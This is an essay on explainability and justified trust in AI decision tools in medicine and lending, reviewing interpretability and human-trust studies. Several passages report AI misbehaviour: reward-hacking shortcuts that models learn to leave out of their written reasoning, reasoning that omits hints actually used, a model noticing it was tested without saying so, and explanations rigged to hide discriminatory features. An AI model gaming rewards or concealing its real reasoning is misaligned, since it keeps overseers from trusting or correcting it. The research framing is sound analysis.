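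The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Players who had spent phase 2 studying unrelated AlphaZero games might also have improved, just by learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players already look for moves that aren't obvious. That's plausible, but the player who began with 0 out of 12 could have improved a lot from a general hint. The new puzzles may also have been easier, because random assignment can easily leave a difference in difficulty when each phase has only about four puzzles per concept.

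The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people are able to learn, because the researchers filtered out nearly all of the candidates before any grandmaster saw them. They kept only those that another network could learn, although many of the rest were probably familiar ideas or applied to a single position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) suggests caution, based on a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

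Still, the result suggests that experts can sometimes understand reasoning that is unfamiliar to them. The grandmasters seem to have learned something new from examples without any explanation. But they were among the best players in history, had time to study each position in depth, and could see from the moves why a plan worked. The fraud analyst looking at the strange interval between purchases has none of these advantages.

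### Reading the inside of a language model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network operates by examining its internal activity. One of the best-known teams is at Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main goal used to be to fully understand a network's mechanisms by breaking the network into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Smith and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has also turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

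Translating internal activity into text is going better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the language model under study. One copy learns to turn a list of activations into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

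However, the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. A description could help the second copy rebuild the numbers and still mislead a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods. In one case study, an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised that it was being tested, although it had not written this anywhere. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

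Lindsey is also concerned that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A doctor who reads such a model's written reasoning may therefore see less of what led to its answer.

Some researchers are more optimistic about fully understanding neural networks. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence that individual neurons respond to jumbles of unrelated things. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and only 2–4% were unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project that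 Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, but it has some independent support. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also finds that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier researchers assumed. The neurons Shone and Dunlap selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

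If Cammarata is right, unfamiliar concepts are a smaller obstacle than many researchers feared, but length is still an obstacle. A list with a clear one-line label for each of a million neurons would be a million lines long, and it would still leave out how the neurons combine to produce a drug recommendation. For now, these tools mainly help specialists who can inspect a model's internal activity, and few doctors in clinics can do that.

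### Human experts are opaque too

A common reply is that human experts can't explain their own judgements very well either. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance and struggle to say how. Yampolskiy himself describes people as "black boxes" and cites experiments in which patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected made up reasons for actions they had already taken. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that it is a double standard to demand more transparency from algorithms than from people.

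Hospitals could not operate if every decision required a complete and accurate explanation. But we trust a radiologist mainly because she has passed exams, colleagues have seen her work for years, and she can lose her licence, rather than because of her explanations. If people often invent explanations for their own judgements, that is also a reason to be wary of a language model's fluent rationale, which may be no better connected to the process that produced the answer.

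A model can be easier to test than a human expert such as the radiologist. A bank can rerun a model on the same application thousands of times, changing only the postcode, and see how the score changes, whereas a loan officer can't forget an application and judge it afresh. But a single model may score every application that a bank receives, so a fault in it can affect far more people than one loan officer's prejudice.

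## What makes trust in a model justified, with or without an explanation

Like a radiologist, a model can have a track record, and some philosophers think a good enough record makes an explanation unnecessary. Others think a doctor should also be able to examine and challenge the reasons for a model's output. Both sides want justified trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy the model is for the task. A doctor can fall short of this by trusting a poor model too much or a good one too little.

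### Trust in a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives an account of trust that several later papers build on. In this account, a person can trust a model only if she thinks that acting on its output might lead to something bad. A loan officer who acts on a credit score takes such a risk, because the applicant may default. If she already knows the answer or doesn't care whether it is right, trust isn't involved. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that researchers who just ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task aren't measuring trust.

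Trust also has to be trust that the model will do some stated thing, which Jacovi and colleagues call a contract. A loan officer can trust a model to predict defaults correctly but distrust it on another contract, such as treating applicants of different races alike. Contracts depend on context too, since a model that classifies common cases well may do badly on patients with rare features.

A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model if she believes it can keep the contract and makes herself vulnerable to what it does. Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes that trust. It must then be possible, at least in theory, to change her trust by changing the model's ability to keep the contract.

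### Changing the model to test the trust

Under this definition, researchers could test whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust in a model, changing the model's real quality, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

Suppose three teams of fraud analysts use a model that judges 90% of payments correctly. Each team estimates how many payments out of 100 the model gets right. The bank then disconnects some of the model's data, which cuts its accuracy to 70%, but leaves the analysts' screens unchanged. The analysts spend a month finding out which payments were fraudulent, then estimate again.

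| Team | Estimate when the model is 90% accurate | Estimate when it is 70% accurate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 74 | −14 |
| B | 88 | 87 | −1 |
| C | 65 | 50 | −15 |

Team B's trust is almost entirely unwarranted. It must have come from something other than the model's accuracy, such as the vendor's reputation. But nobody could have discovered this from the first round, when Team B's estimate was as good as Team A's.

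A real experiment would need a control team whose model stayed the same, because trust can change for other reasons. It would also be unethical for a hospital to sabotage a model that doctors are using on patients. Researchers can use old cases instead, but that removes most of the risk that trust is supposed to require.

The timing of the experiment also matters. A doctor may trust a model because it passed a demanding test last year. If an engineer secretly damages the model today, the doctor's trust won't change this month, so the experiment would count that trust as unwarranted, even though she would not have trusted the model if it had failed the test. For a fair result, researchers would have to change the model's quality before the test and check whether her trust changed too.

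The result may also depend on how researchers measure trust. Solans, Beretta and Portela (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, gave people advice of varying accuracy while they played a game. The participants mostly behaved sensibly, neither avoiding the advice nor following it blindly. But their stated willingness to accept the system afterwards tracked its accuracy less closely than their behaviour had. A questionnaire alone would have made their trust look less warranted than their choices suggested.

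### Warranted, appropriate and calibrated trust

Researchers use several similar terms for well-placed trust, often interchangeably. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers and tried to distinguish these terms in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*. They call trust appropriate when a person judges the model's trustworthiness correctly, and calibrated when she reaches that judgment by correcting her trust over repeated use. Warranted trust must come from the model's trustworthiness.

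Team A had all three. Team B's trust was appropriate at first but never warranted. Warranted trust can still be the wrong amount. Team C's trust was warranted because it fell when the model got worse, but it was 25 points too low at first and 20 points too low a month later.

Reliance differs from trust because it is what a person does with the model's advice. An exhausted doctor with no time to think may follow a model she distrusts, and another may trust a model completely but order a second test because hospital rules require it. Some papers in the review blur this distinction. For example, one defines appropriate trust as the share of tasks in which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice, which is a measure of reliance.

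### Three hard cases

Trust in a model can be correct and still unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a company with a large budget, which may build both an accurate model and an attractive interface. A doctor who trusts the model because of the interface is right only by luck. Jacovi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy. Trust of this kind does no harm while the model stays good, but if an update makes the model worse and the interface stays as attractive, doctors may keep trusting it.

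Another of their cases is a model that is right half the time on a yes/no question. Suppose it is right for 90% of salaried loan applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and the bank sees equal numbers of each. A loan officer who knows this can follow the model for salaried applicants and do the opposite for self-employed ones, and she will be right 90% of the time. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its correct answers from its mistakes. An explanation might reveal the pattern of errors, but so would a table of test results for each group, which requires no knowledge of how the model works.

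Distrust can also be warranted. A doctor might refuse to use a pneumonia model on a child because she knows it does badly on children. Her distrust comes from a real weakness in the model, and she can still use it for adults. A colleague who ignores the model for every patient because he dislikes computers will also be right about the child, but his distrust is unwarranted because it doesn't come from any weakness in the model. A third doctor, who has never heard of the model, neither trusts nor distrusts it.

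### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers object that we can rely on machines but not trust them. Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance partly by how we react when things go wrong. If a friend breaks a promise, we feel betrayed, but if a stool collapses, we just feel annoyed, because a stool has no intentions toward us.

Jacovi and colleagues reply that people do attribute intentions to AI, so "trust" describes their attitude better. Many people do, but that doesn't show that the attitude makes sense. Another reply is that trust in medical AI can be indirect trust in the people who build and regulate it, who do have intentions. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study about diagnosing rare diseases, takes up this suggestion from Georg Starke and colleagues. The interviewees pointed out that doctors also need to trust the tool's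 performance, since well-meaning people can build a bad tool.

The international panel in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* agreed to define trust minimally, as giving a system discretion over a specific task. Under that definition, the dispute matters little to a doctor deciding whether she has good grounds for following a model. It matters more after a mistake, because a patient can demand an answer from a doctor or a manufacturer, but not from a model.

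### Trust from reasoning and trust from a record

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning. The user has to understand how the model actually reasons, and that reasoning has to match her existing idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, such as its results on a test. They compare the model to a doctor, whom we may trust because she cites respected studies or because she has a long history of correct diagnoses.

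A user can have intrinsic trust in a model without following every detail of its reasoning. A loan officer, for example, may only want to know that a model ignores the number of commas in an application letter. But the user does need some prior idea of what good reasoning would be. A person with no medical training can read a small decision tree for diagnosing pneumonia but can't tell whether its questions are sensible, so reading it gives them no intrinsic trust.

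Intrinsic trust therefore faces the dilemma Rayid Ghani described, that people most need an explanation on tasks where they know too little to judge one. The fraud analyst, for example, has no prior belief about the exact interval between two purchases. Intrinsic trust also requires a faithful explanation. A loan officer might trust a model because the screen lists high debts, when the score really came from the applicant's postcode. The officer would then be approving of reasoning the model did not use.

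Extrinsic trust avoids both problems, but it depends on the quality of the evaluation. Jacovi and colleagues list three kinds of evaluation: an expert's opinion, the model's results in actual use, and a set of test cases with known answers. Test results justify trust only if the cases resemble those the model will meet, the world doesn't change much in the meantime, and the score measures whether the model fulfills the contract in question. The last condition can be hard to meet even with perfect data. For example, researchers define fairness mathematically in several ways, and no model can satisfy them all.

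### How an explanation could contribute

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, treat trust as relying on something without monitoring it much. Their ideal is trust that is both warranted and "justified", meaning that it rests on good reasons. To foster such trust, an explanation would have to give a doctor good reason to believe that the model is reliable, and that belief would have to lead her to check the model less.

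They describe four doctors. The first rarely checks the model because she has used it many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its logic with the engineers. The second, who is more careful, also thinks well of the model but keeps checking for mistakes that a skilled person should catch. The third, an enthusiast, has stopped checking because colleagues praised the tool or because it is easy to use. The fourth started her job a few days ago and checks everything because she has no basis for an opinion yet. Only the first doctor has the ideal kind of trust, though the fourth doctor's caution is reasonable.

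Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can bring a doctor to this ideal. An explanation doesn't show how often the model is right. And a doctor who studies an explanation before accepting a diagnosis is monitoring the model, which on their account is the opposite of trusting it. Engineers can use explanations to find and repair faults, but the tests of the repaired model give doctors their reason to rely on it.

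They argue that explanations have a more promising role when a patient trusts a doctor and a model working together. Suppose an experienced dermatologist disagrees with a model about whether a patient has skin cancer. She hesitates to overrule the model because it is more accurate than the average dermatologist with her experience. A heat map then shows that the model's answer depended mostly on pixels far from the lesion, so she follows her own judgement. The patient can trust the pair more because the doctor doesn't trust the model completely.

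Whether this works depends on how well doctors choose when to overrule the model. Suppose a dermatologist and a model disagree about 100 lesions, and the model is right about 60 of them. If she always defers to the model, she gets 60 right. If heat maps persuade her to overrule it 30 times, and it is wrong in 20 of those cases, she gets 70 right. But if it is wrong in only 10 of them, she gets 50 right, and the patients would have been better off without the heat maps. We can't determine by philosophical argument which outcome is more likely.

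Ferrario and Loi also suggest that explainability can stand in for evidence of how well a particular doctor does with a particular model, because little such data exists. This seems too generous, because if we don't know whether explanations make doctors more accurate when they work with models, the patient learns very little from their presence.

### The case for relying on tests

Doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories have sometimes hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would help stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers also gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin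 A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because those who took the supplements had higher rates of cancer and death.

An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because she knows nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors seldom know that much about a disease, so a careful trial often deserves more confidence than the theory behind a treatment. If a model is like a drug, regulators should approve it for specific uses after comparing it with existing care, and keep checking it, even if nobody can explain how it works.

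Advocates of testing can also interpret the pneumonia model differently. It rated asthmatic patients as less likely to die, which was correct for patients who received the usual care. The danger was that a hospital might use its predictions to decide who needed care, a different task for which nobody had tested the model. On this view, a clear statement of what the model had been tested for would have protected patients without anyone inspecting its curves. That is correct but incomplete, since somebody had to notice that the two tasks differed, and the researchers noticed because they could read the model.

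Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, use a theory called computational reliabilism to defend testing. Under this theory, people are justified in believing a model's results, even without seeing inside it, if the model is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

They also argue that explanation methods only move the problem from the model to the explanation. Suppose an algorithm explains a model by producing an attractive heat map. The doctor still needs a reason to believe that the heat map shows how the model works. The explaining algorithm may be as opaque as the model, and using another algorithm to explain it would raise the same problem again.

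This is a serious objection to trusting post hoc explanations without testing them. It is weaker against an interpretable model such as a short scoring table, where the doctor reads the model itself. Reliabilists can also defend post hoc methods by arguing that if a reliable but opaque model can justify a doctor's belief about a patient, then a reliable but opaque explainer can justify her belief about the model. Researchers would have to test the explainer's reliability, for instance by changing the inputs it identifies and checking whether the model's score changes.

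Another argument for testing is that it could save lives. If an opaque model finds 90 cancers out of 100 and an interpretable one finds 87, a hospital that insists on the interpretable model misses three more. Some writers have called the preference for interpretability a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this alone gives designers a reason to take interpretability seriously. If that preference led doctors to act on 85% of the interpretable model's correct warnings but only 70% of the opaque model's, patients would benefit from about 74 warnings with the interpretable model and 63 with the opaque one. These percentages are invented, though, and doctors who say they prefer a system won't necessarily use it better.

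### What tests can miss

Even Durán and Jongsma think that reliability is not enough to justify acting on a result. A model may reliably detect a tumour in an 85-year-old, but whether to operate depends partly on what he wants from his remaining years. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that some of their arguments are compelling but that there are still reasons for fear. One difficulty is that facts and values can be hard to separate in medicine. For example, a cancer model that gives only a yes or no needs a cut-off, and whoever sets it decides how many needless biopsies to accept for each early diagnosis. The doctor can't weigh that choice against her patient's wishes if she doesn't know about it.

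Populations also change. When a hospital buys a new scanner or a recession changes who applies for loans, last year's accuracy figure may no longer hold. Continued testing can catch this if the correct answers become known quickly. A bank soon learns whether a payment was fraudulent, but a loan may take years to go bad. Doboszewski and Elder, who defend the use of opaque methods in astronomy, would trust them only where other methods provide independent checks on the results, but a loan officer usually has no such check.

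A model's average accuracy can hide poor results for one group. A model that is right about 95% of 10,000 patients could be right about 97% of the 9,500 in the largest ethnic group and only 57% of the other 500. Everyone in this debate should want accuracy reported for each group, but the figures for small groups are rough. With 40 patients, an accuracy of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Researchers can also check only the groups they think of. An explanation indicating that a model gives surprising weight to an applicant's postcode may suggest one they missed.

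Some models pass a test by relying on a shortcut. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of each image. A model could predict pneumonia from the mark. If the hospital tests the model on a random fifth of its X-rays, the same mark will appear in the test images, and the model will do well for the wrong reason. It would fail at a hospital with different machines, so a test there would expose the problem. A heat map with a bright spot in the corner might expose the problem sooner and with far less work, but it might also miss it, so the test at another hospital is still worth doing.

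Better testing can do much to solve these problems, but it helps much less when a person wants to contest a decision. If a bank refuses an applicant, hearing that its model is 95% accurate doesn't tell her whether her own refusal was a mistake. Her file might include a debt that belongs to someone with a similar name. The model would then have worked exactly as it did in the test and still produced an unjust result. Accuracy figures can justify the bank's general trust in the model, but to find an error in her own case, the applicant needs to know which facts counted against her.

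### The model's record on similar cases

A model's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to how well it does on patients like the one a doctor is treating. One remedy is to show the doctor the model's record on similar cases. Trust based on that record is still extrinsic, because it comes from the model's results instead of its reasoning, but it varies from case to case.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for doctors. It bases this advice on a controlled study of 272 people, in which showing the model's overall accuracy did not improve decisions but showing its record on similar past cases did. However, the participants were not doctors. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), the original report of the study, describes them as American adults recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants.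 They judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year.

Each participant saw a table listing a person's age, education, type of employer, working hours and other details. After 10 practice cases, participants judged 40 more. They learned after each case whether they had been right, and could earn a bonus of up to $4 for good performance. The model, a large collection of decision trees, was correct in 32 of the 40 cases.

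The researchers produced the local record by training a separate decision tree to predict where the model would make mistakes. This tree sorted people into groups with similar characteristics. A participant might read that the model was 80% accurate overall and 82.5% accurate for similar individuals. Another group of participants saw the model's confidence in each answer, calculated by averaging the probabilities from the model's own trees.

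| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No advice | 78.0% |
| The model's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Copying the model's answer every time would have given a score of 80%. Participants who knew only the model's overall accuracy scored slightly lower, which makes sense because that figure didn't show which answers to reject. Those who saw confidence scores or local records scored slightly higher than the model, by at most one case in 40.

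The evidence for local records is weaker than the recommendation suggests. Their advantage over the overall accuracy figure was 1.9 percentage points, about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The statistically significant gains were over the group without advice, which the researchers recruited separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Confidence scores did at least as well as local records, but the researchers had chosen cases where both signals were above 80% or both were below it, so the study could hardly have found much difference between them.

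The original results suggest that the local record did harm when the model was "wrong but confident", although Gurney and colleagues say it was especially valuable then. The model was wrong in eight of the 40 cases, and the researchers had arranged for the signals to be low in four of these and misleadingly high in the other four. Compared with seeing only the model's answer, local records cut the odds that a participant would follow the mistake by about 45% when the signals were low. When the signals were high, local records nearly doubled those odds and confidence scores almost tripled them, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

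Gurney and colleagues also note that participants made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the system, and suggest that people learn how far to trust a system through exposure rather than explanation. The study can't show this, because every group had exposure through feedback after each case, and no group saw an explanation of how the model had reached its answer.

A hospital that tried local records would also have to decide which patients count as similar. If the groups are broad, the model's accuracy for each is close to its overall accuracy and adds little information. If they are narrow, a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses may match only eight earlier patients. Even if the model was right about seven of them, its true accuracy for such patients could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%.

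## How explanations can raise trust without justifying it

A loan officer can use a model's record on similar cases to estimate how often it will be wrong. An explanation is supposed to give her a further reason to trust or doubt a particular score. This works only if the explanation reflects what the model did and she understands it, compares it with sound knowledge of lending, and adjusts her trust according to what she finds.

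Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a high risk score mainly because she missed two rent payments. The screen shows this correctly, and the loan officer trusts the score a little more because she knows that people who miss rent often miss loan repayments too. If the screen had correctly shown that the score came from the applicant's first name, the officer would have trusted it less. Her trust would therefore depend on how the model works, as warranted trust should. But if each of the four steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about 41% of the time. Trust can also rise when a step fails, because a bad explanation often looks like a good one.

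### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

A heat map should depend on what the model has learned. To check this, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a neural network's weights, which store what it has learned, with random numbers and compared the new heat map with the original (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). In one version of the test they randomised the layers one after another, and in another they randomised only a single layer.

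The simplest example is a model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It can be explained by how fast the output changes as each input changes, which is the pair (w₁, w₂). If the trained weights (3, −1) are replaced with random ones, say (0.2, 0.7), the explanation changes completely, as it should. A heat map that hardly changes when the weights do can't reveal much about what the network learned.

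Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, whose maps tend to trace the edges of objects. A program that outlines objects without using the network can produce similar pictures. On a chest X-ray, such a map would outline the ribs, the heart and any mass. A doctor might well find it convincing, but she would find it equally convincing if someone had randomized the model's weights.

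But the test can be unfair to a method. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, almost any map will mark that object, even a map for a random network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, because it marked the object the network had learned to name and its maps for a random network looked different. The plain gradient method also passed. Since the result depends on the images and the task, a hospital would have to repeat the check on its own kind of scan.

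Passing the randomisation test proves less than researchers sometimes claim. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of a new image classifier, found that its heat maps changed a lot, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong regions. Pathology researchers widely use heat maps to validate models that read tissue slides, yet *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) observes that hardly anyone has investigated whether the maps are valid.

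### Methods that disagree about the same decision

LIME might list a loan applicant's debts as the main reason for her score, while SHAP lists her short employment. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues studied how ML practitioners deal with such conflicts. 84% of the practitioners they interviewed had run into them in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an online study, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

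LIME and SHAP can give different reasons for the same score without either being wrong, because they measure somewhat different things. But the bank will probably show the loan officer only one list of reasons, and she has no way of knowing that another method would have produced a different list. A bank that wanted her to accept the scores could choose whichever method gave the most respectable reasons.

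*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responds to conflicting explanations by training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often, with a setting that controls how much. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) compared several explanation methods on three neural networks that look for breast cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue. The average overlap between two methods' maps ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, depending on the pair. At those values, two maps that each mark 100 pixels would share 52 to 71 of them. The overlap was far from perfect, but the methods did not contradict each other, since they all tended to mark enlarged, irregular cell nuclei, which pathologists also look for.

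GradCAM++, which uses the final layers of the network to find important regions, produced the maps that best matched pathologists' own markings, but SHAP's maps were the most faithful to the network. When da Silva progressively blanked out the pixels that SHAP ranked highest, the network's estimated probability of cancer fell by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.57 for GradCAM++. The gap is small, and da Silva sensibly recommends GradCAM++ for routine work because it takes 0.06 seconds per image instead of SHAP's 14.2. Still, a pathologist who chose between the two by eye would probably pick GradCAM++, the less faithful method.

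The comparison with pathologists' markings covered only patches where the network had correctly found cancer. It therefore can't show what the maps look like when the network is wrong, which is when a pathologist would most need a warning. No pathologists used the maps to make a diagnosis either.

### Written reasoning that leaves out the real reason

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and a doctor might take that reasoning as a record of how it reached the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted option once the hint was added, it had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its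 reasoning in about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

A similar omission could easily mislead a doctor. Suppose a referral letter mentions that a colleague suspects pneumonia, and the model bases its diagnosis on the letter, but its explanation mentions only the shadow on the X-ray. The doctor would think she had two independent opinions when she had only one.

Training can make such omissions more common. Developers train language models by rewarding answers that score well, and a model sometimes learns shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated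 with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model's written reasoning would have included about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the 126, so anyone who judged the model by that reasoning would have thought it was improving. Meanwhile, the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46.

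In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change. One small run isn't enough to establish how often this happens elsewhere, but a model trained to write explanations that doctors like may also learn to leave out whatever they would object to.

A model's written reasoning can become unfaithful even when no training penalty targets shortcuts. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models that learned to cheat on their tasks. When training also penalised the models for drifting from their original behaviour, they still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described genuine attempts to solve the problem.

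None of these experiments involved doctors or loan officers. Written reasoning can still be useful. Even at the end of Google's run, nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts appeared in its written reasoning. A doctor learns something important if the reasoning shows that the model is relying on a colleague's guess, but she can't conclude that the model isn't using the guess because the reasoning leaves it out.

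### Explanations that hide forbidden features

An explanation can predict a model's answers accurately and still mislead the reader about how the model works. Suppose everyone in a lender's records who lives in one district belongs to the same credit union, and nobody else does. The model refuses people from that district. An explanation that cites credit union membership as the reason will match the model's decision for every applicant, even though the model never uses membership.

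Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether such explanations could win people's trust. They recruited 47 law students, who all said they were at least somewhat familiar with how US judges decide whether to release a defendant on bail. The students marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use and which it should leave out. They most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

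The researchers then built a model that went against the students' wishes by using race and gender and ignoring the two facts they wanted. The model was a set of if-then rules that people could read directly, and it correctly predicted about 83% of outcomes in the test data. The researchers produced three explanations, each a simpler-looking set of rules that gave the same answer as the model in at least 97% of cases. They could leave race and gender out of an explanation because other facts in the data, taken together, carried much of the same information.

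In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random. They then answered, yes or no, whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Same answer as the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and court record | 98.9% | 10% |
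| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and court record only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group probably had only 8 to 11 people, but the difference between the top two rows and the bottom two is far too large to be due to chance. Almost all of that difference came from hiding race and gender. Adding the two welcome facts did not raise trust when race and gender were visible, and the difference between 70% and 88% amounts to only a couple of people.

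The researchers had warned participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The warning was correct, and a careful reader could have worked out from it that a model might use race even if the explanation didn't include it. Most participants apparently didn't work this out, since their reasons for trusting or distrusting the model mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the rules they saw.

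In the study, law students rather than judges decided whether they would deploy a model, which is different from making a decision about a defendant. Students whose explanation showed race and gender distrusted the model about as much as those who saw its real rules, so an explanation can lower trust when it should.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested a possible remedy with the six students who had not taken part in the main experiment. These students could explore different explanations, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that experts should be able to ask about the features that worry them instead of accepting whichever explanation they receive.

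A vendor could exploit the same weakness on purpose. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone who builds a discriminatory model can get LIME and SHAP to produce innocent-looking explanations of it. A bank could unintentionally mislead its own loan officers in much the same way if it removed sensitive features from its explanations to avoid upsetting people.

### Experts who trust what they already believe

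Even an expert who reads an explanation correctly needs something to compare it with in order to judge it. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), participants rated their trust in explanations that came with a faithfulness score. The lay participants, who were students, tended to go by the score. One wrote, "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct". Doctors tended to trust explanations that fitted what they already knew about medicine.

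The doctors' approach makes sense because they have relevant knowledge that the students lack. But a doctor who judges explanations only by how well they fit her medical knowledge will trust a plausible but unfaithful one that names the usual symptoms, and distrust a faithful one that names something unfamiliar. Her knowledge may also be wrong, as surgeons' theory about radical mastectomy was. Some doctors in the study recognised these problems and said that accuracy can matter more than interpretability where knowledge of the field is limited.

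### Trust that follows the wrong cues

The mere presence of an explanation can raise trust. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a bare request and 93% agreed when it came with the empty reason "because I have to make copies". A real reason, being in a rush, did no better than the empty one. With 20 pages, the empty reason had no effect, so people seem to pay more attention to reasons when the favor is larger.

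Malin Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect with software in 2019. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals, and received either no explanation, a real one or a placebo that gave no information about how the prototype chose. People trusted the prototype about as much with placebo explanations as with real ones. With ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and choosing a meal is not a high-stakes decision. But the result is a good reason for trials to include a group that sees placebo explanations.

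A doctor may also treat explainability itself as a sign of quality. If doctors chose tools this way, a hospital could end up with a worse model because the vendor had attached better explanations.

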